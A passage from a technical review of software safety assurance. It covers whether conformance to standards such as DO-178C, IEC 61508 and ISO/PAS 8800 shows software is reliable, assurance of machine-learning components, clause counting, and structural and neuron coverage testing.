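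They describe the step as a change of subject from integrity to assurance. Integrity concerns how often the function fails, and assurance is justified confidence in a claim about that failure rate. A developer can have excellent evidence that a program fails once a year, or only weak evidence about the reliability of a program that will never fail. Rigorous methods may improve both the program and the evidence, but a record of the methods does not show how often the program fails.

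DO-178B stated that developing software to a particular level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software", so safety engineers cannot use software levels as they use hardware failure rates. DO-178C kept the warning. IEC 61508 is less clear. *Software SILs*, an article in a newsletter for safety engineers, reports that the safety integrity level (SIL) began as a label for a safety function's required behaviour and a suitable set of software methods. According to the article, IEC 61508 then added target failure rates, which implied that the methods could achieve them. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *What do we know about software reliability?* explains that the standard deliberately attaches no probability to design mistakes. Instead, it gives components a qualitative "systematic capability". A component with capability 3 may be used in a SIL 3 function,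 and developers can claim a higher capability if they used more of the listed techniques.

Short (2019) notes in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* that the European standard for railway software prescribes the same methods for SIL 3 and SIL 4, although the target failure rates differ by a factor of ten. The methods alone therefore cannot explain why SIL 4 software should fail ten times less often than SIL 3 software.

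A defender does not need to claim that a standard delivers an exact rate. The more modest claim is that each required activity removes some faults, so that few survive them all. Guerra and Hinde describe a "barrier model" that makes this precise. Each stage of development introduces faults, and each review or test catches some proportion of those that remain:

N = Σᵢ Rᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − Dᵢⱼ)

N is the number of faults left per thousand lines of code, Rᵢ is the number of faults of type i that developers introduce per thousand lines, and Dᵢⱼ is the proportion of the remaining type i faults that barrier j catches. The product covers every barrier that a type i fault has to pass.

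Suppose, with invented numbers, that programmers make ten coding mistakes per thousand lines. Review catches 60% of them and testing catches 90% of the rest, which leaves 0.4 per thousand lines. The team also makes two requirements mistakes per thousand lines. Review catches half of these, but testing catches only 10% of the rest, because the testers derive the expected results from the same faulty requirements. That leaves 0.9. The pattern follows Guerra and Hinde's expectation that module tests catch coding faults well and requirements faults poorly. Requirements faults start out one-fifth as common as coding faults and end up more than twice as common, which fits Daniels and Tudor's view that requirements are the weak link.

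The model also reveals a problem with relying on conformance alone. The expected number of faults grows with the length of the program, but Guerra and Hinde point out that the verification techniques required by IEC 61508 do not depend on how long or complex the software is. They use a result from reliability theory to show why this matters:

mean time to failure ≥ eT ÷ N

In this formula, N is the total number of faults in the program, T is the time it has been in operation, and e is about 2.718. The bound assumes that each fault causes failures at a constant rate and that engineers remove it once it has caused one. A fault with failure rate φ goes unnoticed for a time T with probability e^(−φT), so it contributes φe^(−φT) to the expected failure rate. This contribution is at most 1/(eT), reached when φ = 1/T, so N faults together contribute at most N/(eT).

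At 1.3 faults per thousand lines, a 50,000-line program would contain 65 faults. After 10,000 hours of operation, the formula would guarantee an average of at least 418 hours to the next failure. For a program twice as long, developed in the same way, it would guarantee only 209 hours. These are worst-case limits, and the real figures could be far better. But both programs could conform to the same standard at the same level, so conformance alone cannot establish that both are reliable enough.

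To use the barrier model for a real standard, someone would have to measure how many faults developers introduce and how many each required technique catches. Guerra and Hinde wrote in the 2020s that there was still no evidence that the techniques a standard requires are enough to reach the reliability it calls for.

### What it would mean for a standard to work

Researchers cannot test whether a standard works until they decide what "work" means. Graydon and Holloway describe four possibilities, which call for different evidence.

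In the most demanding sense, a standard works if it bounds the uncertainty in a claim about the software's behaviour or its effect on safety. On this view, the requirements act as a series of filters, each of which may catch faults that others miss, and certifiers then judge whether the faults that could remain pose an unacceptable risk. The argument from conformance needs the standard to work in this sense. Graydon and Holloway think current knowledge is too limited to say whether any standard does.

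A standard might instead help developers avoid or catch specific mistakes. If earlier systems often responded too slowly, a new requirement might make slow responses rarer. Researchers could test this by counting them before and after the change. A drop would be useful evidence, but it would not cover new kinds of mistake, including any that the standard itself introduced.

Standards may also promote competence. Developers may learn good practice by reading them, or the difficulty of conforming may keep incompetent companies out of the market. Several workshop participants thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software if nobody required them to follow a standard. If they are right, conformance may indicate a capable team without being the reason its software is safe.

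Finally, a standard might improve safety by giving assessors leverage. An assessor who can refuse a certificate can press a company to adopt a safer design, even if the standard's requirements are vague. The benefit then depends on the assessor's judgement and authority, so a company that assessed itself against the same standard might gain much less.

How far a good result carries over to other systems depends on which of these possibilities is true. If aviation software is safe mainly because expert certifiers question its developers, copying the text of DO-178C into another industry would leave out the main cause of that safety.

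### What the evidence shows

McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, looked for evidence that the risk from software varies with its integrity level. According to Habli and colleagues, McDermid concluded that the evidence did not support the assumption that processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates. McDermid called the assumption questionable but acknowledged that this assessment was not conclusive.

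Finding no evidence of a difference is only weak evidence that none exists, especially when the data are so poor. Weaver and colleagues explain that investigators struggle to detect software failures in accidents, companies treat failure data as commercially sensitive, and the required failure rates are extremely low. Comparisons between levels are also biased because software at the highest level often does a different job. A higher fault rate there could reflect a harder problem, and a lower one could reflect a simpler design.

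German (2003), in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, reports that static analysis, which examines code without running it, found no significant difference in anomaly rates between military aircraft software at DO-178B's Level A and Level B. Level A, the highest level, adds the MC/DC testing criterion. German gives no counts for the comparison, and not every anomaly can cause a dangerous failure.

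Daniels, who took part in the work, also disputed the result in the 2019 mailing-list discussion *Thorough Test Suite?*, saying that time pressure led the analysts to examine the code before anyone had tested it. If so, the comparison could not show whether Level A's extra testing removed more faults. Another participant asked whether this was true of all the code or only of the parts Daniels had seen. In another message, Daniels dated the analysis to about 1996 and recalled that the team examined only Level A and Level B software because analysing everything would have cost too much. The two levels are very similar, with 66 objectives for Level A and 65 for Level B in Kelly's list. A comparison with software from much lower levels, or from outside the standard altogether, would have been more informative.

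Short tried to measure failure rates for railway signalling equipment at SIL 4. Published data on a European train-control system and four types of interlocking, which prevents conflicting train movements, covered about 710 million equipment hours. Short knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of such equipment. Assuming there had been one gives an accident rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

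But the SIL 4 target concerns unsafe failures, most of which do not cause accidents. Short estimated the ratio of unsafe failures to accidents from cases in which British trains passed a red signal. From 1992 to 2001, these cases led to four accidents, while about 200 a year were potentially dangerous, or about 500 for every accident. If unsafe signalling failures lead to accidents about as rarely, the data support only a claim of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour, which is the target range for SIL 2.

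This does not mean that the equipment performs at SIL 2, because Short had no usable figures for many systems in service. Short estimated that including them might bring the result to about 10⁻⁸, the edge of the SIL 4 range, but that estimate relies on guesses about how much equipment exists. The study was therefore inconclusive, although it shows that better records could largely settle the question for railways.

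Even a clearly good safety record would leave its cause uncertain. Short included some interlockings older than the standards because their designers had already followed the practices the standards later codified. This is reasonable for estimating the failure rate of such equipment, but it also means that the good record might be due to careful engineers who would have built safe equipment anyway.

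Aviation has the strongest record. Daniels and Tudor count about 27,000 commercial jets in service and nearly 30 years of experience with the software guidance DO-178B and its successor. They say that in that time nobody has attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that was developed under this guidance and implemented its requirements incorrectly. They conclude that satisfying the guidance has been sufficient for the software part of certification.

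The record is strong evidence that aviation's safety system as a whole produces software that rarely departs from its requirements in a catastrophic way. It is much weaker evidence that DO-178B is responsible. Graydon and Holloway point out that the industry also has careful developers, who could account for both its conformance to the guidance and its safety. Nobody has properly measured the correlation between conformance and safety, which would be hard because accidents are rare, the guidance has changed, and assessors interpret it differently. The record also might not hold for more complex or autonomous systems. Daniels and Tudor's count excludes, by definition, accidents like Warsaw, where the software did what its requirements specified.

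Controlled experiments could separate some of these causes. Daniels and Tudor describe a 2018 trial in which engineers planted 48 errors in automotive requirements and designs and compared three ways of finding them. Human review, a commercial design-checking tool and a tool based on formal methods, which use mathematical proof, all found the 48 errors. The formal tool, which Tudor's company makes, took 60–80% less time and also found an error that nobody had planted. The trial is evidence about how long techniques take, not about a standard as a whole.

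Testing a whole standard would be harder. Graydon and Holloway note that companies are reluctant to release defect records, that professional developers rarely have time to take part in experiments, and that students may not be good substitutes. A technique's value may also depend on which other techniques are used with it, so researchers cannot just add up the results of separate experiments. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary could collect and anonymize companies' data, and that employers could give staff time to take part in experiments, as they already do for reviewing papers.

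### Combining conformance with direct evidence

Weak evidence for standards is not a good reason to abandon them. Some requirements, such as version control, have a clear rationale even without an experiment. Graydon and Holloway accept this reasoning but add that a standard could include every known necessary condition and still fail because of one nobody had recognised.

The alternatives to following a standard can also be worse. Kelly gives the example of medical devices, which historically had no strict regime for software safety. In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered Baxter Healthcare to recall its Colleague infusion pumps, and it traced some of the safety problems with infusion pumps to software defects. The case shows that software defects can reach patients when developers have few obligations to look for hazards, although one case cannot show that a standard would have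 prevented these problems.

Some companies want regulators to accept software that follows no standard if it has a long enough record of service. Daniels and Tudor object that software with such a record can still contain obvious mistakes. They give the example of a program whose counter returns to zero after 65,535, causing a wrong output. The program would work 65,535 times and fail on the next run, but a competent code review could find the mistake before the program is ever used.

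Habli and colleagues propose keeping the process but basing the main argument on the product. In their example, the hazard is that software might launch a long-range missile too early. Two different software components must permit the launch, so neither needs to meet the original numerical target alone, provided they are unlikely to fail together. Testing and a mathematical analysis support the claim that each component does its job, and process evidence supports those results.

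This makes weaknesses easier to find. An assessor can ask whether the two components are different enough. Daniels and Tudor cite a 1986 experiment in which programs written by separate people failed on the same tests far more often than expected. A general statement that the missile's software conforms to a standard would not point the assessor to that problem.

The product argument narrows the inductive gap but does not close it. Even with tests and analyses, someone has to judge whether the resulting confidence matches the required failure rate, and Habli and colleagues accept that this judgement will always be subjective. The advantage is that the judgement now concerns the function that could cause harm, and the developers have to write down their reasons.

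Guerra and Sheridan (2014), in *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?*, argue that the two approaches complement each other even for systems with modest safety requirements. British nuclear regulation already calls for both "production excellence", which includes following suitable standards, and independent measures to build confidence in the finished system. If an assessment finds weaknesses in the development process, the licensee has to compensate with measures that target them. For example, if test records for a sensor's alarm function are missing, the licensee could run new tests of that function.

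Guerra and Sheridan describe two instruments that may look alike because both lack development documents. The first has been on the market for years, and its manufacturer followed the good practice of its time but has since lost records and staff. Tests, code analysis and a record of faults in the field may be enough to justify using it. The second was developed haphazardly, and nobody kept track of versions. Its test results may look just as good, but an assessor cannot be sure that they apply to the instrument on sale. Guerra and Sheridan therefore regard configuration management, the control of versions and changes, as the most important process evidence that even a product-based case needs.

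During development, each approach can also catch problems that the other misses. When a plant replaces an old instrument with a supposedly equivalent digital one, the owners may see little need to document the requirements. A standard gives the assessor grounds to insist on this documentation, which may reveal that the new instrument interacts with the plant differently. A hazard analysis of the new instrument can reveal requirements that a conformance check would miss. Guerra and Sheridan base these examples on their own assessments, which they altered and merged for publication, so the examples show how combining the approaches could help but do not measure how much it does.

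Conformance can contribute little to a safety case when no suitable standard exists yet. Guerra and Hinde note that standards take years to incorporate new development practices, and that in the meantime some technologies, including machine learning, may need a justification based on behaviour. Developers can still follow the parts of existing standards that apply, such as those on version control and independent testing. But they have to work out for themselves how the new technology might fail and what evidence would show that it does not.

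## What the guidelines for learned components ask developers to show

In 2017, before the car industry had a guideline for learned components, Salay and colleagues measured how much of the first edition of ISO 26262, from 2011, still worked for such components. They assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside individual software units and would connect the units with ordinary code, so they concentrated on the 34 of the standard's 75 software techniques that apply to units.

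Some of these techniques apply unchanged, mainly those that treat the unit as a black box, such as testing values at the edges of the permitted range. Fault injection also applies, because an engineer can cut connections in a neural network or change its parameters at random. Other techniques need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which engineers go through a program step by step. They cannot do this directly with a network. About 40% of the techniques do not apply because they only make sense for code. Many of the techniques that ISO highly recommends do apply, but mostly at the lower integrity levels, where a failure would do less harm.

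The result depends on the assumption about units. A network that turns raw camera images directly into steering commands has no units as ISO 26262 defines them, and retraining can change its internal structure arbitrarily. Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard not encourage such designs.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, then separated two causes of the problem: developers cannot fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, and cannot interpret a trained network. For each cause, they calculated what share of the standard's verification methods (checks such as inspections and walk-throughs) and testing methods remained usable. They counted highly recommended methods twice as much as recommended ones and averaged the results over the four ASILs.

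| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but engineers can interpret the component | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but engineers cannot interpret the component | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector has both problems, and the table doesn't cover that combination. But a method that fails under either condition should also fail when both hold, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods would remain.

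Both studies are now dated, and their percentages measure how well a list of methods fits, not how much safety is lost. A method that catches hardly any faults counts as much as one that catches most of them if ISO recommends both equally strongly. The 2017 study's suggestion that the standard should state what a technique is for and let developers choose how to achieve it has aged better. For example, the standard could require accepted ways of making software clearer instead of forbidding programmers to use one variable name for several things. The developers of a neural network could try to meet that requirement, but someone would have to judge whether they had succeeded. The newer guidelines have moved a long way in this direction.

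### ISO/PAS 8800

The main guideline for learned components in cars is now ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement than a full international standard, and ISO already lists it for revision.

According to its introduction, ISO considers it impossible to give detailed process or product requirements that would make the residual risk (the risk that remains after all safety measures) acceptably low, because AI has so many applications and changes so quickly. The document instead sets out principles for a project-specific assurance argument. In effect, this gives up the last premise of the argument from conformance, that meeting the requirements makes dangerous faults rare enough, and developers have to argue that point anew for each project.

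The document extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers shortfalls that occur without a malfunction. Its chapters cover safety requirements, design, data, testing and monitoring on the road, during which developers have to re-evaluate the assurance argument periodically. Each of these chapters ends with a list of work products, such as a verification report. Hazard analysis is outside the document's scope and remains the job of the team responsible for the whole vehicle.

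### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, works through the example of a component that detects stop signs in camera images for a self-driving car. The example covers a single pass through the process and leaves out some of the guideline's requirements.

The developers start from the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They convert this into a tolerable chance of missing any one sign, and then into a requirement for each video frame, because the camera records the same sign many times as the car approaches. The component has to detect a stop sign in the correct location in 95% of the frames in which one exists within 80 metres. In each frame without a sign, it has to report none with a probability above 99%. It also has to place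 each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At ten frames a second, the limit on false detections would permit about one every ten seconds. The software that controls braking therefore has to wait until enough frames show the same object, and the component's safety depends on how well the software does this.

The developers next translate the three requirements into a measure that suits machine learning. They choose mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines misses, false detections and position errors, and set a minimum of 0.90. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to justify that such refined requirements are reasonable, and Hawkins notes that they must show that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements.

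Justifying a performance measure is harder than it sounds, because a component can pass and still violate the safety requirement. For one type of sign, the score is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of reported signs that are real) against recall (the share of real signs that the component reports). Suppose a detector finds 92% of real signs, cannot find the other 8% at any setting, and never reports a false one. Its score of 0.92 passes, but the safety requirement allows it to miss only 5%. The developers would need a separate limit on misses or a better argument. An assessor who checked only that the file contained a justification would not notice the problem.

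The component also has to reach 0.90 in varied conditions. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Together they make 1,728 combinations, and under one data requirement the dataset must include samples of every viable combination. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign. Having one image of each kind of sign in each combination would take 74,304 images. Some combinations cannot occur, and the developers merge some kinds of sign, so the requirement may still be achievable. In the example, the dataset has too few images of heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones. Whether the dataset then meets the requirement depends on which combinations they call viable.

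The images also come from Germany, although the car will drive in Britain. The developers remove signs that do not apply on British roads, but the data still lack British signs that do not appear on German roads. Another requirement is that the data contain equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations, which define far more than 43. These gaps may matter little for a component that only has to recognise stop signs, but an assessor would want the developers to explain why.

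The developers train many candidate detectors, starting from a network trained for an autonomous truck. They test the candidates on images they set aside, pick the one with the best trade-off between misses and false detections, and record their reasons. People not involved in development then assemble a new set of images, including difficult combinations such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. The chosen network's score stays at 0.90 until simulated haze reaches 0.5 on the scale used in the test.

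If the operational design domain (ODD) includes thicker fog, the component does not meet its requirement there. ISO/PAS 8800 allows for this by requiring the developers to report any such limit to the vehicle team, which might then restrict the car to lighter fog. So developers can conform to this clause with a detector that fails in thick fog if they report the failure, but the car is safe only if the vehicle team acts on the report.

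### The six stages of AMLAS

The BSI example closely resembles AMLAS, the York method that SMIRK's developers followed. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a template that developers fill in with their own claims and evidence to form part of a safety case.

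| Stage | What developers have to produce, besides the argument |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, derived from the hazards, design and environment of the whole system |
| 2. Requirements | The same requirements in terms that suit machine learning, and results from validating them |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification, and results from checking them |
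| 4. Learning | A trained model and the results of internal tests |
| 5. Verification | Evidence that the model meets its requirements on inputs that were not in the training data |
| 6. Deployment | The model integrated into the system, and results from testing it there |

A safety requirement can most easily lose its meaning in the second stage. In one of the guidance's examples, a car has to identify pedestrians at a crossing in their correct position. For the learned component, this becomes a requirement that every box it draws around a pedestrian is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. A detector that never draws a box would satisfy this requirement, so the developers need another one to limit missed pedestrians. The validation in stage 2 is meant to catch such gaps.

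AMLAS also relies on work outside its scope. Its top claim is that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. The argument explicitly assumes that those requirements are correct, and Hawkins and colleagues expect the safety case for the whole system to justify that assumption. This matters because SMIRK met its braking requirement in both of its simulated collisions. The method mainly covers components that learn from labelled examples before release. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, say that it is not primarily concerned with generative models such as large language models. They also warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous, because a well-made template can make a poor case look sound.

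### The aviation draft

Aviation has stayed closer to the older kind of standard. EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, and its American counterpart SAE International are jointly preparing a document numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983. Like DO-178C, it consists of objectives that vary with the severity of a failure. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, developers apply it to a "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models together with the data processing they need.

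Developers first set requirements for the constituent, manage its data, and train and verify the model. They then implement the model in aircraft software or hardware, using existing standards such as DO-178C. Moving the trained model to the aircraft needs care because the aircraft's computers are much more limited than the ones used for training. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that tests of individual software or hardware items cannot show whether the model still behaves as it did after training. Developers have to check this after putting the items together.

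The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled data and do not change in service, and it will go no higher than level C. The committee has not agreed on guidance for learned components at levels A and B, aviation's highest, which are for software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. If the hazard assessment assigns a function to either level, the developers cannot use the document. The restriction is sensible, but it excludes the functions for which strong evidence matters most.

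The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has objected that the draft emphasises the development process over the deployed model. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for manufacturers, report that the FAA wants requirements and evidence about the model itself, covering its precision, expected error, confidence in its outputs, sensitivity to small changes in the input, behaviour inside and outside its ODD, and the completeness of its data.

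The FAA has approved a means of compliance for a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins described the network's operational design domain and training, and supplied test results. The function has a low integrity level because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The network still had to meet the full requirements of that level.

The committee and the York researchers also describe safety differently. In its presentation, the committee calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Paterson and colleagues insist that showing a component performs well is different from showing it is safe, because safety depends on how and where a system uses the component. The two positions are closer than their wording suggests, since the committee's draft relies on a hazard assessment of the whole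 system. But the committee's wording makes it easy to overlook that the threshold a component meets may itself be wrong.

ED-324 is still a draft, so nobody can yet conform to a final version. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave a publication date in the third quarter of 2026. *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the committee's page on the EUROCAE website, lists a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked uses are due in June 2027. If a company claims to follow ED-324 before it is published, an assessor should ask which draft the company is using.

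### When conformity is itself a judgement

Hawkins's example lists 29 requirements from ISO/PAS 8800. Ten of them depend on words such as "sufficient", "suitable", "appropriate" or "adequately", or explicitly require a justification or an argument. For instance, developers must define sufficient measures to ensure that the component fulfils its safety requirements, and argue that those measures are effective.

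Assessors of conventional software also use judgement, for example about whether a review was thorough, but they can often confirm that a team performed a listed activity without deciding whether the product is safe. Under ISO/PAS 8800, an assessor has to examine the case for the component to confirm that the measures are sufficient. A claim of conformity is based on that examination, so its value depends on who carried it out and what they looked at.

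Adding a certificate of conformity to a safety case also risks counting the same evidence twice. Suppose developers argue that their detector is safe because of its test results, and an assessor accepts the argument and confirms conformity. If the developers then cite the certificate as further evidence, they have added the assessor's opinion of the test results, not another test of the detector. That opinion may be worth having, especially if the assessor is independent and found mistakes.

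This approach lets an assessor reject a weak case even when the developers have completed every item on a checklist. But two competent assessors may disagree, and a developer may not know in advance what will satisfy them.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is meant to reduce this uncertainty. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and leaves the choice of design and test methods largely to developers. To help them avoid omissions, it gives long lists of topics. Some are mandatory, and developers may set others aside if they give a reason. An assessor can easily see whether a safety case addresses a topic such as sensor failure, but still has to judge whether it addresses the topic well. The aviation committee drew on both UL 4600 and AMLAS, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues.

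### What conformity means in law

Following a standard can also have a legal effect. The EU's AI Act imposes requirements on high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. If a system conforms to a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the European Commission's request, authorities must start by assuming that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity applies only once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard. It does not extend to requirements that the standard omits, and authorities can still act against a conforming system that turns out to be dangerous.

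ISO/PAS 8800, AMLAS and UL 4600 do not give this presumption. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for this purpose. The first draft to reach formal public comment was prEN 18286, on quality management, in October 2025. Conforming to such a standard could help a company meet its legal duties, but it would mainly supply process evidence.

The duties are not yet in force. A July 2026 amendment, described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

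The Act does not apply most of its high-risk requirements directly to cars and aircraft, but requires the Commission to take them into account in the separate rules for each sector. For aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to write a general framework first, then acceptable means of compliance, and finally changes to the rules for particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving towards these domain-specific requirements. EASA's first proposal refers to the draft of ED-324, and the committee wants the finished document to become a recognised means of compliance, as DO-178C is for conventional software.

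For cars, UN rules put more weight on the developer's argument. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering. The manufacturer must give the approval authority a description of its safety concept, supported by an analysis of how the system deals with hazards. The authority spot-checks selected hazards to see whether the argument is understandable and logical, and whether the system implements it. It also examines the validation plans and runs its own tests. Drafts from 2025 of a broader UN regulation on automated driving would explicitly require a safety case and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management.

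These legal effects determine what an authority will accept and who has to prove what, but they add no evidence about the system. For example, a detector's 3% miss rate does not change when the Official Journal lists a standard.

### Counting clauses

Developers often summarise their conformance as the share of a guideline's clauses that their evidence addresses. Software can calculate this share for several guidelines at once. One compliance tool from 2026 mapped 23 of 26 selected requirements across several frameworks, a coverage of 88.5%.

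The figure means that the tool found a match for 23 of the 26 requirements that someone had selected. How much that shows depends on which requirements were selected. If the frameworks contained, hypothetically, 200 requirements in total, the same 23 matches would amount to 11.5%. The percentage also doesn't reflect the importance of the three unmatched requirements, which could concern the format of a document or the whole of verification.

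A match may not show that the developers have fulfilled a requirement either. In the stop-sign example, a tool could link the requirement for a justification to a document that gives reasons for the 0.90 threshold. The link would be correct even if the document did not account for the detector that scores 0.92 but misses too many signs. This problem is especially serious for guidelines that ask for good arguments, because it is much easier for a tool to find an argument than to judge whether it is good.

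Clause coverage also cannot measure how many hazards the evidence addresses. A requirement to carry out a hazard analysis is one clause, whether the analysis finds three hazards or thirty. Hazard analysis is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, so coverage of its clauses is entirely separate from coverage of hazards. For example, the vehicle team might never consider that a driver who is supposed to supervise the car could stop looking for stop signs because the car usually detects them. The detector's developers could still meet all 29 requirements in Hawkins's list. Adding the hazard later would lower hazard coverage but leave clause coverage at 100%.

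Clause counts are more useful for finding gaps than for showing that there are none. For example, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to evaluate the differences between the computers they used for development and those in the car. If no document addresses that clause, an engineer knows what to look for and may discover that nobody has tested the detector on the car's own computer. Mapping several frameworks together can also save work, because the same test report may address a clause in each. That report then raises the coverage of every framework, even though it describes only one test.

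## Testing the parts of a program and the neurons of a network

Structural coverage is the share of a program's or network's internal elements that a set of tests exercises. It concerns the software itself, unlike a guideline's clauses, which are about what developers did. Engineers have long measured structural coverage for ordinary code, and since 2017 researchers have tried to measure it for neural networks.

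### Statements, branches and conditions

Suppose a car follows the rule "if A and (B or C), then brake". A means that the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, B means that the main camera detects a pedestrian, and C means that a second camera detects one. TTF stands for a test in which A and B are true and C is false.

Statement coverage is the share of statements that at least one test runs. TTF runs the braking command, so that test alone gives this tiny program 100% statement coverage. Branch coverage also requires a test in which the decision is false, such as FTF. Those two tests give 100% branch coverage, but neither B nor C changes between them. If the programmer had typed "not C" by mistake, the program would pass both tests, and the car would brake for objects that neither camera had recognised as a pedestrian.

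Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter. It requires tests which show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three conditions have eight combinations of values, but four tests are enough:

| Test | A: collision predicted | B: main camera | C: second camera | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | brake |
| FTF | false | true | false | do not brake |
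| TFF | true | false | false | do not brake |
| TFT | true | false | true | brake |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, and their outcomes differ. The same is true of TTF and TFF for B, and of TFF and TFT for C. A program with the mistaken "not C" would now fail the TFF test, because the car would brake. The more conditions there are, the more tests MC/DC avoids. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC may need only 11 tests.

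Tests that achieve full MC/DC can still miss a simple mistake. Suppose the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "(A and B) or C", so that the car brakes whenever the second camera detects a pedestrian, however far away. This program gives the correct outcome in all four tests, and the tests also achieve 100% MC/DC on the faulty code. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) tests a decision of the same form with a set that, in the letters used here, has FFT in place of FTF. That set also achieves 100% MC/DC but would catch the misplaced brackets, because the faulty program would make the car brake in FFT when it shouldn't.

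### What code coverage is for

Under DO-178C, engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code those tests exercised. Level C calls for statement coverage, Level B adds branch coverage (called "decision coverage" in DO-178C), and Level A adds MC/DC.

The most useful result is the list of parts that no test reached, because each may reveal a missing test or requirement, according to NASA's handbook. Suppose the tests never run a branch that lowers the braking force on wet roads. A team that only wanted higher coverage could write a test from the code and record whatever the branch does as the expected result. This would raise coverage without anyone checking whether the car should behave that way.

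Code coverage cannot reveal missing code. If the programmer forgot the second camera and wrote "A and B", three tests could give 100% MC/DC without involving the second camera. A test written from the requirements would expose the omission, which is why DO-178C starts with requirements-based tests.

High coverage is also a fairly poor predictor of how many faults a set of tests will find. For *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes generated 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs and counted how many small, artificial faults each set caught. Bigger sets had higher coverage and caught more faults. But among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage predicted no better than simpler ones. German's disputed comparison of Level A and Level B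 aircraft software suggests the same conclusion.

Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. Tests cannot reveal a mistake in a line of code they never run, but they can also miss one in a line they do run. Some mistakes, like the misplaced brackets, appear only with particular values.

### Neuron coverage on a small network

These measures provide almost no information about a neural network. The program that runs a network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so processing a single photograph can execute nearly all of its code. The network stores what it has learned in the numbers used for those multiplications.

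DeepXplore, a testing system from 2017, counted neurons instead. A neuron adds up the values from the layer before it, each multiplied by a learned weight. In many networks, it outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test.

Sun and colleagues give a toy network that is small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three neurons each:

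h₁ = 4x + y, h₂ = −2y, h₃ = −x + y

k₁ = 2h₁ − 7h₂ + h₃, k₂ = 3h₁ + 6h₂ − 5h₃, k₃ = −h₁ + 4h₂ + 9h₃

Any negative result becomes zero. Three inputs give these values:

| Input (x, y) | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | k₁ | k₂ | k₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

With a threshold of zero, the input (0, 1) activates four of the six neurons, for a coverage of 67%. Adding (0, −1) activates the other two, so two tests reach 100%. The input (0.1, 0.1) produces a pattern that neither test produced, with k₁ and k₂ active and k₃ inactive, but coverage can't rise above 100%.

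The score also depends heavily on the threshold. If the threshold is 5 instead of zero, the first two inputs cover only k₂ and k₃, and coverage falls from 100% to 33%. The same happens in real networks. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports that the standard test images for ResNet20, an image classifier, covered 100% of its neurons at a threshold of zero, 99.2% at 0.5 and 14.0% at 0.75.

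### Finer ways of counting

Researchers have proposed many refinements of neuron coverage, mostly because the plain version is easy to achieve. Usman and colleagues compared several of them on the same test images. The table shows their results for ResNet20 and for a small network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway's centre line.

| Measure | What the tests have to reach | ResNet20 | Runway network |
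|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | A value above 0 in each neuron | 100% | 67.7% |
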